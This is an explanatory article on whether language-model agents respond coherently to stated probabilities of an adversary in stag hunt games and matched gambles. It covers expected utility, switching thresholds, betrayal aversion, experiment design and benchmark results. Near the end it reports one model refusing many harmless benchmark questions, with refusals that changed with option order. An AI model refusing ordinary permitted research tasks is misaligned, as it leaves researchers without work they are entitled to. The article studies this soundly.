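# Do language model agents adjust their risk-taking in games coherently to stated probabilities?

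## Choosing under stated odds of an adversary

A language model agent is a language model that chooses actions, for itself or for a user, instead of only answering questions. Suppose an agent can either rely on a partner for a joint job, and do well if the partner is honest, or do a smaller job alone with a certain result. Its prompt gives a 10% chance that the partner is an adversary, a player who will act to make the agent's risky action fail. Whether the agent should still rely on the partner depends on the payoffs, which can be used to calculate the exact chance of an adversary at which a sensible agent would switch to working alone.

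The 10% is a stated probability, meaning that the prompt gives it and the agent does not have to estimate or learn it. In many other experiments on risk, the agent has to work out the odds itself. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), models played 120 rounds against two predators. The instructions gave the rewards and the penalty for an attack, but the models had to learn from experience how often each predator attacked. A model that does badly in that game may have learned the odds wrongly, or learned them well and failed to act on them. Stating the odds rules out the first explanation.

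Agents that work for users commonly have to rely on strangers, such as when they buy from a new seller or run code that another agent wrote. A developer who knows that 3% of the sellers on a marketplace are frauds would like to put that figure in the prompt and have the agent be suitably cautious, and more cautious if the figure rises to 20%. This only works if the agent adjusts its behaviour to the stated probability.

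### The game and its threshold

In economics, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own. A payoff is that result expressed as a number. The game used here is a version of the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters choose separately what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Charness and Jackson (2007), in *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, tested people with the payoffs below. DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI’s Strategic Risk-Taking*, later tested a language model with the same payoffs.

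| Agent's action | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag (risky) | 9 | 1 |
| Hare (safe) | 8 | 8 |

Hunting the stag is risky because its payoff depends on who the other player is, while hunting the hare is safe because it always yields 8.

In the plain stag hunt, the partner is another hunter who might go after a hare out of caution. Stated odds of an adversary add a second type of partner. A cooperative partner hunts the stag, while an adversary leaves the agent to hunt it alone, for a payoff of 1. The agent gets the same payoff whether its partner abandons the stag out of malice or caution, so the same calculation applies to both.

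Write R for the good risky payoff (9), L for the bad one (1), S for the safe payoff (8) and p for the chance of an adversary. The risky action pays R with probability 1 − p and L with probability p, so on average it pays

(1 − p)R + pL = R − p(R − L).

The threshold probability, p*, is the value of p at which this average equals S. Solving for it gives

p* = (R − S)/(R − L) = (9 − 8)/(9 − 1) = 1/8, or 12.5%.

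With no chance of an adversary, the risky action yields 9 and the safe action yields 8. When the probability of an adversary, p, is 0.125, the risky action yields 8 on average and the two actions tie. At p = 0.5 it yields only 5, so relying on the partner is clearly worse. The agent with the 10% warning should rely on its partner, but only by a small margin, because the risky action yields 8.2 on average. Compared with hunting hare, the agent gains 1 with a good partner and loses 7 with an adversary, so it needs at least seven good partners for every adversary to match the safe payoff.

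The threshold p* depends on the payoffs. If the safe payoff drops from 8 to 5, p* rises to 1/2, and an agent facing a 30% chance of an adversary should now take the risky option, where before it should have chosen the safe one.

Economists use the same quantity to study people. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) defines it as the highest chance of the other player hunting hare at which stag still has at least as high an expected payoff as hare. The paper pools eight earlier experiments with 970 people, in which this threshold ranged from 1/8 to 2/3. The 9/8/1 game is therefore at the low end of the range tested on people, where even a small chance of the other player hunting hare makes stag the worse choice. People hunted stag more often when the threshold was higher, though the rates varied a good deal between experiments with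 the same threshold. However, the participants weren't told any odds and had to guess what the other player would do.

Some of that guessing can remain even when a prompt states p. The formula assumes that a partner who is not an adversary will certainly cooperate, but the agent may doubt this. If p is 10% and the agent suspects that an ordinary partner hunts the hare 5% of the time, the chance of ending up with 1 is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%. That is over the threshold, so the safe action is better. At a stated 10%, any suspicion above about 2.8% has the same effect. A model that plays safe at those odds may therefore have calculated correctly but included the chance that an ordinary partner hunts the hare. To rule this out, an experiment has to specify how the ordinary partner behaves.

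### Expected utility and risk attitude

So far, a payoff of 8 has counted as exactly eight times a payoff of 1, but a chooser may not value them in that proportion. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its outcomes' values to the chooser, each weighted by its probability, and expected utility theory recommends the action with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents the theory as an account of how people should choose and notes that it poorly predicts how they do choose in many real situations, so departures from it are not unique to language models.

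In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli illustrated the gap between money and value with a lottery ticket that had an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. On average it pays 10,000, so a rich man does well to buy it for 9,000. A pauper who had 9,000 ducats would be foolish to buy it, because the ducats he might lose matter more to him than the extra ones he might win.

A utility function puts this into numbers. The square root, for example, grows more slowly as payoffs rise, and it turns the payoffs 9, 8 and 1 into utilities of 3, about 2.83 and 1. With these utilities, the same formula gives a threshold of (3 − 2.83)/(3 − 1), or about 8.6%. This chooser therefore gives up on the stag at a lower probability of an adversary, even though the game is the same.

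Choosers differ in risk attitude, which is how much expected payoff they will give up to avoid risk or to take it. A risk-neutral chooser gives up nothing and switches when the chance of an adversary reaches 12.5%. A chooser whose utility is the square root of the payoff is risk averse. One whose utility is the square of the payoff is risk seeking and doesn't switch until the chance reaches about 21%. In general, a chooser is risk averse if their utility curve flattens as the payoff grows, and risk seeking if it steepens.

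A chooser's attitude to risk can be expressed as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as a given gamble. At p = 0.10 the stag pays 8.2 on average. Its expected utility to the square-root chooser is 2.8, the same as that of a sure 7.84. The hare pays a sure 8, so this chooser takes the hare, while a risk-neutral one takes the stag. Each choice is correct given the chooser's attitude to risk. One choice at one stated probability can therefore almost never show that a model has made an error, and tests of coherence have to check whether many choices are consistent with each other.

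How risk averse a sensible agent would be depends on the stakes. If 100 is added to every payoff, as though the hunter already had a full larder, the square-root chooser's threshold rises back to 12.3%, close to the risk-neutral threshold. An agent spending small sums from a large firm's budget therefore has little reason to be much more cautious than a risk-neutral agent, though one handling someone's rent money has more.

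An agent that acts for a user should presumably apply the user's risk attitude. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) proposes doing this by surveying the person or company, fitting a utility function to the answers, and training the model to choose according to that function. People do not always take the same risks for others as for themselves. In Charness and Jackson's experiment, they hunted the stag 61% of the time when playing for themselves and 44% of the time when a silent partner would receive the same payoff.

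Researchers do not always use terms for risk attitudes in the economist's sense. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* labels one persona risk-averse but instructs the model that the best choice is "the one with the highest average payoff", which is risk neutrality. A model that followed this instruction would switch at exactly 12.5%.

The theory also requires p to be the same whichever action the agent picks. If the partner is a second copy of the same model reading the same prompt, the agent's choice is evidence about what the partner will do, and philosophers disagree about how expected utility should treat such evidence. A clean test keeps p the same by setting the partner's type in advance and telling the agent so.

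### How a model produces a choice

A language model writes out a decision one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling.

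Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers. The programming site Real Python explains that the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If the only possible answers are "stag" and "hare", and the score for "stag" is higher by 1, the model answers "stag" 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the model answers "stag" every time. Such a result in an experiment deserves some suspicion, because it would look the same whether the model leaned towards "stag" slightly or overwhelmingly.

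Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how engineers sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The answers varied because of traffic on the server, which handles several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives very slightly different scores, which is enough to change the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. One would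 expect such near-ties to matter for choices close to the threshold, if the model's scores for the two actions are also close there.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. With reasoning off, a one-word answer depends on the scores for the first token or two. With reasoning on, the model can first work out 9 − 8p and compare it with 8. But the reasoning text is sampled, so one run may set up the calculation correctly while another starts with the risk of betrayal, and the two can reach different actions.

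Some newer models do not let experimenters turn off reasoning or choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning is always on, a request to disable it returns an error, and developers should omit the temperature setting. Anthropic's model list shows that Claude Opus 5.5 also always reasons. Developers can still turn off reasoning in the older Claude Opus 5, but according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, it accepts only the default temperature. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can. Results from older models at temperature 0 with reasoning off therefore come from settings that some of the strongest models do not offer.

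What researchers can do is send the same prompt many times and count. The result is a share of risky choices at each stated probability, and some noise in it is no disgrace. Wang and colleagues use a standard model of noisy choice in which the chance of the risky action is

1/(1 + e^(−βD)),

where D is the expected utility of the risky action minus that of the safe one, and β says how sharply the chooser responds to the difference. For a risk-neutral chooser in the 9/8/1 game, D is 1 − 8p. With β = 1 the stag's share is 73% at p = 0, 50% at p = 0.125 and 5% at p = 0.5. With β = 5 it is over 99%, 50% and practically nothing. Noise makes the switch more gradual but leaves the halfway point at 12.5%, so a noisy model can still switch in the right place. Finding that place takes a fair number of runs: with 100 runs at a true share of one half, the observed share will usually fall anywhere from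 40% to 60%.

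## What counts as a coherent response

A model's response curve plots its share of risky choices against the stated probability of an adversary. The response is monotone if the curve never rises as that probability increases. It is calibrated if the model switches to the safe action at the threshold implied by the payoffs and its risk attitude, and if the switching point moves with that threshold when the payoffs change. For a noisy model, the switching point is the probability at which the curve crosses one half.

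A monotone response can be badly calibrated. Suppose a model hunts the stag whenever the stated chance of an adversary is below 50%, because the partner is then probably honest, and hunts the hare otherwise. This response is monotone because the model never switches back to the stag as the chance of an adversary rises. But in the 9/8/1 game it still hunts the stag at 40%, where the stag yields 5.8 on average and the hare yields 8. It also still switches at 50% if the safe payoff changes to 2 or to 8.9.

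A response can be calibrated without being monotone if choices are noisy. In the formula for noisy choice, β sets how sharply the model responds to the difference in expected utility. A risk-neutral model might calculate that difference carefully at a stated risk of 10% but carelessly at 5%. With β = 1 at 5%, it hunts the stag 65% of the time, and with β = 5 at 10%, it does so 73% of the time. The rate of stag hunting rises even though the risk has doubled. The rate still crosses one half only at 12.5%, and it would also cross at the correct point with other payoffs.

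If the curve rises but stays on one side of one half, the model may only be noisier at some stated probabilities than at others. That kind of noise doesn't explain a curve that crosses one half more than once, because the model's usual choice has switched and switched back.

### Why a coherent agent switches at most once

Write u for the chooser's utility function. The expected utility of the risky action minus that of the safe one is

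D(p) = (1 − p)u(R) + p·u(L) − u(S) = [u(R) − u(S)] − p[u(R) − u(L)].

The utilities don't depend on p, so the graph of D against p is a straight line even if u is curved. The line slopes downwards because the agent prefers R to L, so it crosses zero at most once. As p rises, a coherent agent therefore either never switches or switches once, from the risky action to the safe one.

The argument also applies to games without a fully safe action. If the first action is better than the second by an amount a when the partner is cooperative and by an amount b when the partner is an adversary, then D(p) = (1 − p)a + pb. This is also a straight line, but it may slope up or down.

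People often treat a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is when they choose, which economists call probability weighting. To allow for it, replace p with a weight w(p) that increases from 0 to 1 as p does, and give the good outcome the remaining weight, 1 − w(p). Then

D(p) = [u(R) − u(S)] − w(p)[u(R) − u(L)].

This is no longer a straight line, but it still falls throughout, so it crosses zero at most once. Weighting only changes where the agent switches. For example, a risk-neutral agent that treats a stated 5% as 12.5% will switch at 5% instead of 12.5%. Neither risk attitude nor an increasing weighting can explain an agent that switches back, so something else must be changing along with the number in the prompt.

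### Five response curves

The table gives the share of runs in which each of five imaginary agents hunts the stag in the 9/8/1 game. The last two rows are examples, since a flat curve can be at any height and a curve can rise and fall in many ways.

| Response curve | p = 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% | Passes one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100% | either | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
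| Noisy (logit, β = 1) | 73% | 50% | 27% | 5% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Matching (1 − p) | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Flat | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | never |
| Rising and falling | 40% | 70% | 60% | 20% | 5% | two points |

The step belongs to a risk-neutral agent without noise. Risk aversion moves it to the left.

The noisy curve follows the logit formula for noisy choice, and economists call this kind of behaviour quantal response. The more points a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. At p = 25%, hunting the stag earns 1 point less on average than the alternative, and the agent does it 27% of the time. At 50%, it earns 3 points less, and the share falls to 5%. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fits an extended version of the formula to 22 models in 13 games and calls β the precision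 of the decision.

Some evidence suggests that language models choose roughly in this way. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) fitted logistic curves to the choices of four open models, and of people, in all 144 games of a standard catalogue of two-player, two-action games. Three of the models responded to the difference in payoffs about twice as strongly as people did, and chose each action about equally often when the payoffs favoured neither. However, the prompts gave no odds, and the researchers calculated the payoff differences as if the other player chose each action half the time. The result is therefore evidence about the shape of the curve, but not about how a model responds to a stated p.

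The matching curve comes from an agent that imagines one partner, drawn according to the stated odds, and then plays its best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against that partner. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, calls this posterior-sampling best response. At p = 25%, the agent imagines an adversary a quarter of the time and takes the hare. The rest of the time it imagines a cooperative partner and hunts the stag. Hunting the stag yields 7 on average at those odds, so the agent averages 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 8 = 7.25, compared with 8 for always taking the hare.

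Kang proves that, in general, when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this loss can't exceed the probability that two independent draws would produce different partners. Here that probability is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375, which is 3 points on the game's scale. The actual loss is 0.75 points, well below the limit. The loss peaks at about 1.5 points, when p is around 56%.

It is less clear whether language models behave like this on their own. Kang argues that exact best response describes them poorly because they sample their output, and that posterior sampling is a better approximation. But Kang's experiments built the sampling into the procedure. The software prompted the model to name one strategy the opponent might be following, then simulated the possible replies and chose the best. Random output alone doesn't produce the matching curve, since the logit agent is also random. At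 p = 25%, the logit agent hunts the stag 27% of the time and the matching agent 75%, so an experiment could easily distinguish them.

The matching agent can look calibrated if the experimenter uses only one set of payoffs. It chooses the stag half the time when the stated probability of cooperation is 50%, whatever the payoffs are, because the stag is always the best response to a cooperative partner and the hare to an adversary. If the safe payoff happens to be 5, the risk-neutral threshold is also 50%, so the agent seems to switch in exactly the right place. To distinguish the two agents, the experimenter has to change the payoffs and check whether the switching point moves with them.

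The flat curve counts as monotone because it never rises, so monotonicity is a weak test of coherence. The flat agent in the table ignores the odds, yet at p = 25% it earns 7.7, more than the matching agent.

### When an odd curve is reasonable

A flat curve is correct when one action is dominant, meaning better whatever the other player does. If the safe payoff in the stag hunt rises to 10, hunting hare yields more than even a successful stag hunt, so the agent should never hunt stag. Defecting is also dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, even though both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told models in this game how similar the other player was to them, and GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Defecting every time is correct on the standard analysis, although some philosophers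 think the model should cooperate with a near-copy of itself.

Extreme risk aversion can also flatten a curve, by pushing the threshold below the smallest risk that the experimenter tests. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) consider this explanation in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, which tests five models in a game about a shared disaster. Six players hold 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with a given probability. Four of the five models contributed even when that probability was zero, although contributing can then only lose money, whatever the player's risk attitude.

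The 9/8/1 game allows the same test at both ends. Hunting the stag yields a certain 9 at p = 0 and a certain 1 at p = 1, while hunting the hare always yields 8. Any agent that prefers more to less should hunt the stag in the first case and the hare in the second, so a curve that stays flat from 0 to 1 is incoherent for every risk attitude.

This assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its own payoff, which a prompt may not make clear. The basic prompt in the disaster game didn't state a goal. With neutrally worded instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18.0 units on average at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final cash mattered, its average fell to 0.3. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20's hardly changed. For at least two of the models, much of the apparent incoherence at zero risk arose because the prompt didn't state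 a goal, so a test of coherence should state one.

Beliefs about the ordinary partner make a harder case. A benign partner may be afraid of adversaries too, especially after reading the same warning. If s is the chance that a benign partner hunts the stag, the agent gets 9 with probability (1 − p)s and 1 otherwise. The stag is then worth hunting only if

(1 − p)s ≥ 7/8.

The agent needs s to be at least 87.5% when p = 0, and 100% when p = 12.5%. If s falls as p rises, which seems the natural assumption, (1 − p)s falls faster than 1 − p, so the agent switches before p reaches 12.5%, but still only once. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) applies a similar cutoff to a stag hunt in which some agents are corrupted, and warns that models' actions may fit the cutoff even if the models don't estimate how likely the others are to cooperate.

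But s might also rise with p. Suppose the agent thinks that a partner who reads "2%" will be vaguely alarmed and cooperate 88% of the time, while one who reads "6%" will do the calculation and cooperate 97% of the time. Then (1 − p)s is 86% at 2% and 91% at 6%. The agent should take the hare at 2%, hunt the stag at 6%, and go back to the hare by 12.5%. The belief is far-fetched, but it is consistent with expected utility theory, and every choice is correct given that belief.

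Such beliefs are natural in some other games. In a market-entry game, each of two firms wants to enter only if the other stays out, so one more step of reasoning about the other firm reverses the best action. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which most people switched once in stag hunts but several times in entry games, as one would expect if they were reasoning several steps ahead. A curve with several switches is therefore much better evidence of incoherence in a stag hunt than in an entry game.

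Making the partner a program removes the excuse altogether. The prompt can say that the partner is, with probability 1 − p, a program that always hunts the stag, and otherwise one that always hunts the hare. This fixes s at 1, but the model has to be told about the setup. In part of their study, Huynh and colleagues used scripted partners without telling the models, and they point out that a model in that position might sensibly contribute in the early rounds to learn how its partners behave.

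### Risk attitude or misread odds

Suppose a model switches at 8.6% in the 9/8/1 game. It may use the stated probability correctly and be risk averse, with a square-root utility function, or it may be risk neutral and treat a stated 8.6% as 12.5%. Both possibilities produce the same switching point, so one set of payoffs can't distinguish them.

Adding 100 to every payoff helps distinguish the two agents. It raises the square-root chooser's threshold to 12.3%, but the risk-neutral agent that misreads the odds still switches at 8.6%, because its threshold depends only on the differences between payoffs. Risk-averse choosers with an exponential utility function are also unaffected by an added constant, but they become more cautious if every payoff is multiplied by ten. A switching point that stays at 8.6% through both changes is hard to explain by risk attitude.

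Another approach is to measure the model's risk attitude outside the game. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) does this with bets, classing a model as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking by where it switches between a bet and a sure payoff. It divides each model's risk premium by the spread of the bet to compare bets of different sizes.

The right bet to compare with the stag hunt is a matched gamble, in which chance replaces the other player and the odds and payoffs stay the same. At p = 10%, the model chooses between a sure 8 and a gamble that pays 9 with a 90% chance and 1 with a 10% chance. If it switches at 8.6% in both the game and the gamble, its caution has nothing to do with facing an adversary. If it switches at 4% in the game but 8.6% in the gamble, the presence of another player affects its choice.

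### Betrayal aversion

Economists designed this comparison for people. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered participants in Boston a choice between a sure $10 and trusting a stranger. A trustworthy stranger would leave each of them with $15, while an untrustworthy one would take $22 and leave the participant $8. Each participant named the lowest probability of the stranger being trustworthy at which they would trust them. That probability is 1 − p*, because p is the probability that the stranger is untrustworthy. For a risk-neutral person, it is (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 29%.

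When a stranger decided the outcome, participants required on average at least a 54% chance of the good outcome. Other participants, who faced a plain gamble with the same payoffs, required 37%. The average was 32% in a third version, where chance decided the outcome but a second person still received the stranger's payoffs. In terms of p, the chance of the bad outcome, people would accept up to 68% in the third version but only 46% when a person decided.

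The third version is needed because in a plain gamble, unlike in the trust game, nobody else makes a choice and nobody else gets paid. A model whose choices depend on the other player's payoff might behave differently in the gamble just because nobody else gets paid. A matched gamble for a language model should therefore pay a second player whatever that player would have received in the game.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the gap to people's dislike of being betrayed, beyond their dislike of losing money. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment in five more countries and found the same pattern overall. When they analyzed each country separately, the gap was statistically significant in four of the six.

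Later work disputes this explanation. Participants in the trust game had to answer without knowing how many of the strangers were trustworthy, and many people dislike unknown odds even when betrayal isn't involved. In *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) had 248 students bet on a hidden mark on a card, on which snack a partner would pick, or on what a partner would do in a trust game. After accounting for attitudes to unknown odds, they found no betrayal aversion, though the students were less sensitive to differences in likelihood when betting on the trust-game partner. They also cite an experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning that avoided unknown odds and found no betrayal aversion either. However, *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* reports a substantial effect from an experiment designed to isolate betrayal aversion from other causes.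 The evidence for betrayal aversion in people is mixed, and it seems weakest where the odds are known, the case closest to a stated probability.

Betrayal aversion would not make an agent incoherent. It lowers the utility of the bad outcome in the game but doesn't change the utilities in the gamble. If betrayal reduced the utility of a payoff from 1 to −1, a risk-neutral agent would still switch only once, at 10% instead of 12.5%. Reduced sensitivity to likelihood would instead make the curve flatter in the game than in the gamble. A model with a sharp switch in the gamble and an almost flat curve in the game can evidently use a stated probability, but barely does so when the probability is about another player.

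### Mentioning a risk without a number

A prompt that gives a 5% chance of an adversary also tells the model that adversaries exist. A mention effect is a change in behaviour caused by mentioning a risk at all, whatever its stated probability. If every prompt in an experiment states a probability, the experimenter can't detect this effect, because it is the same size in all of them.

The similarity experiment by Kundu and colleagues includes the necessary comparison. Besides prompts with similarity scores from 0% to 100%, they used one that didn't mention similarity and one that listed the score as currently unavailable. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it listed the score as unavailable, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated.

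Responses to a prompt of the second kind need careful interpretation when the risk is an adversary. A model told that its partner may be an adversary, but not how likely that is, has to guess the probability, and a cautious guess is not a mistake. A stricter test compares a prompt that doesn't mention adversaries with one that says the chance of one is 0%. If the partner in both is a program that always hunts the stag, the two prompts describe the same game, and any difference in behaviour is a mention effect.

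A response curve can be monotone even when an agent reacts mainly to the mention of a risk. In the disaster game, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and about the same amount at every positive risk. Its contributions depended on whether there was a risk and hardly at all on how large it was, although extreme risk aversion could produce the same curve.

### How many runs an experiment needs

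Even a flat curve looks jagged in a finite sample. If a model's true share of risky choices is 50% at every stated probability, the observed share will rise at nearly half the steps from one probability to the next. The experimenter has to decide which rises are too large to be due to chance.

Suppose the true share rises from a at one stated probability to b at a higher one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% level of significance, an experiment needs roughly

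n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/(b − a)²

runs at each of the two probabilities. For a rise from 30% to 70% that comes to about 20 runs, for 40% to 60% about 95, and for 45% to 55% about 390. Checking many steps gives chance more opportunities, so the standard for each has to be stricter. With eleven stated probabilities there are ten steps between neighbours, and the 95 runs become about 160.

Many published experiments use far fewer runs. Kundu and colleagues took ten samples for each decision. Huynh and colleagues played ten games per condition and acknowledge that this limits what they can detect. With ten runs at each of two probabilities, even an increase from three risky choices to eight is not quite statistically significant. Zero risky choices in ten runs is compatible with a true share as high as 26%. Ten runs can still reveal a very large reversal. In the similarity experiment,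 Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rose to 70% and then fell to zero as the score rose further. Chance would produce a gap that wide between two sets of ten runs only about 0.3% of the time.

The runs should also be sampled at a temperature above 0, because at 0 a model mostly repeats itself, and 100 runs of one prompt may amount to little more than one observation. Half of the prompts should list the stag first and half the hare, because a model can favor whichever option comes first. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on a game where the two players try to match or mismatch each other's choice. With reasoning on, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning picked whichever letter came first in 82% of its runs. A bias like that would raise or lower the whole response curve and move the point where it passes one half.

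The stated probabilities need to be close together around the threshold. A grid of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on can't distinguish a switch at 12.5% from one at 19%. Eleven well-placed probabilities and three sets of payoffs, each used in both the game and its matched gamble, give 66 conditions. At 160 runs each, that is 10,560 runs per model, not counting the prompts that mention no adversary or give no number.

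## Gambles with stated probabilities

A model that can't use a stated probability when betting on a coin flip is unlikely to use one well when the probability is about what another player will do. A model's behaviour in gambles is therefore the baseline for judging its behaviour in games.

### One gamble against eleven sure amounts

Economists use a price list to find a certainty equivalent. They offer the same gamble against a series of sure amounts and note where the chooser switches. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Luhan Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens were points with no use outside the experiment. In the basic version, the model saw one sure amount at a time, with no sign that there was a list, and answered each of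 the eleven questions 50 times.

The gamble yields 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model should gamble when the sure amount is 9 or less and take the sure amount when it is 11 or more. A model with square-root utility would take any sure amount above 5, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, which equals the utility of a sure 5. The researchers estimated a real model's indifference point by fitting a smooth curve to its share of sure choices and finding the amount at which the curve crosses one half.

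A risk-neutral model is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10 tokens, so its fitted certainty equivalent depends on how it breaks the tie. If it always takes the sure 10 and always turns down the sure 9, the fitted value is about 9.5. If it always gambles at 10, the value is about 10.5. Mikaelson and colleagues describe 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality and 10.02 as risk seeking, but the two may not really differ on a list with steps of one token.

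### The move towards expected value

The researchers gave this list to fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 had 9.29, and GPT-5.6 had 9.49. This means GPT-4.1 would give up about a quarter of the expected payoff to avoid a coin flip, and GPT-5.6 about a twentieth. The smaller models varied more (GPT-5.4 nano scored as low as 7.06), but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within about half a token of risk neutrality.

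They then checked whether four recent models would give the same answers when the prompt changed in ways that shouldn't matter. They varied the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately. They also wrote 37 structural variants, which reword the prompt without changing its content. Some turn "50% chance" into "5 in 10 times", put the options in a table, or use the style of a legal contract or a detective novel. The 31 semantic variants add a sentence saying, for example, that the user's poker group will see the answer or that it is a Tuesday.

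The table gives the results in tokens, rounded to two decimal places. The first row gives the spread of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same, and the other rows give the largest difference between versions of the prompt.

| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
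| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structural variants | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic variants | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A larger number means a less stable model, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. The paper describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others, which contradicts its own figures. The zeros also make the other three look slightly more stable than they were, because the structural and semantic rows leave out the 20% of variants whose results varied most.

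Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the highest. Unlike a judgement, which may change with the wording of the question, this calculation gives the same answer each time. In support, they found that the older OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or when they saw all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

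But difficulty with the arithmetic can't fully explain these results. The researchers also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on more realistic decisions, and had two other models classify the written explanations. In their explanations, most of the older models calculated the expected value, usually correctly, but then chose against it because of details in the story. The newer models more often ignored the story. Among GPT choices that followed expected value, the share whose explanations never engaged with the story rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one. The researchers doubt that the explanations can be assumed to reflect how the models actually decided, but if they do, the older models went wrong in going from the calculation to the choice.

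### Where models still depart from it

Even the newer models don't always maximise expected value. In another test, the researchers offered a gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and raised the stakes from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million. The share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models weren't miscalculating it.

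Caution that grows with the stakes can be coherent. A chooser with $6 million in the bank and logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion, would give up the same 8% at $10 million and almost nothing at $10. The 5% that Opus 5 and Gemini gave up on a $10 gamble is harder to explain, because a chooser with logarithmic utility would give up that much only if they owned about $15.

Five of nine models also chose differently depending on who would get the tokens, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for any other recipient. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a human. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the figures were 9.60 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol had a certainty equivalent of 9.50 for every recipient. A user who dislikes risk, as many people do, might prefer the first two models, but someone who wants an agent to maximise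 average returns would prefer the third.

Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. As the manager of a teachers' pension fund, it chose a sure return of 6% a year over an even chance of 12% or 2%. It had worked out that the riskier fund returned more on average, but argued that a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them, which is ordinary expected-utility reasoning. In another scenario, it preferred a guaranteed 14 unsupervised decisions in every 100 to an even chance of 80 or 10, because it didn't regard autonomy as something to maximise. The benchmark counts this as risk aversion, but the choice is weak evidence of that because Opus 5 wasn't trying to get more autonomy.

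The researchers had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from the main analysis because it refused so many questions, including every one about tokens for itself. They describe this as extreme risk aversion, but a refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount and doesn't yield a certainty equivalent. The refusals also depended on irrelevant details. In the scenario about autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

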